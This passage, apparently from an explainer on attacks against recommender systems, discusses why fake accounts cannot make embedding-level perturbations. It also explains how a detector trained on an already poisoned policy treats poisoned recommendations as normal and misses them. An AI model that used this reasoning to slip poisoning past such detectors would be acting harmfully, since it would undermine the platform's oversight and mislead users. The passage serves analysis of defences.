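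A fake account cannot make these perturbations, because it can choose its own history but not the numbers the system uses to represent another user's history. Of the attacks in the table, the counterfactual attack is the closest to what a fake account could do, and it did almost no harm.

A detector of this kind may miss poisoning altogether, because it learns what is normal from the policy's own choices on unaltered input. When poisoning leads a policy to recommend film D to Ana, her history is genuine and unperturbed. A detector trained on the poisoned policy treats recommending D to people like Ana as normal. One trained on an older, clean policy might detect the change, but it could also raise alarms when a new film became popular for legitimate reasons.
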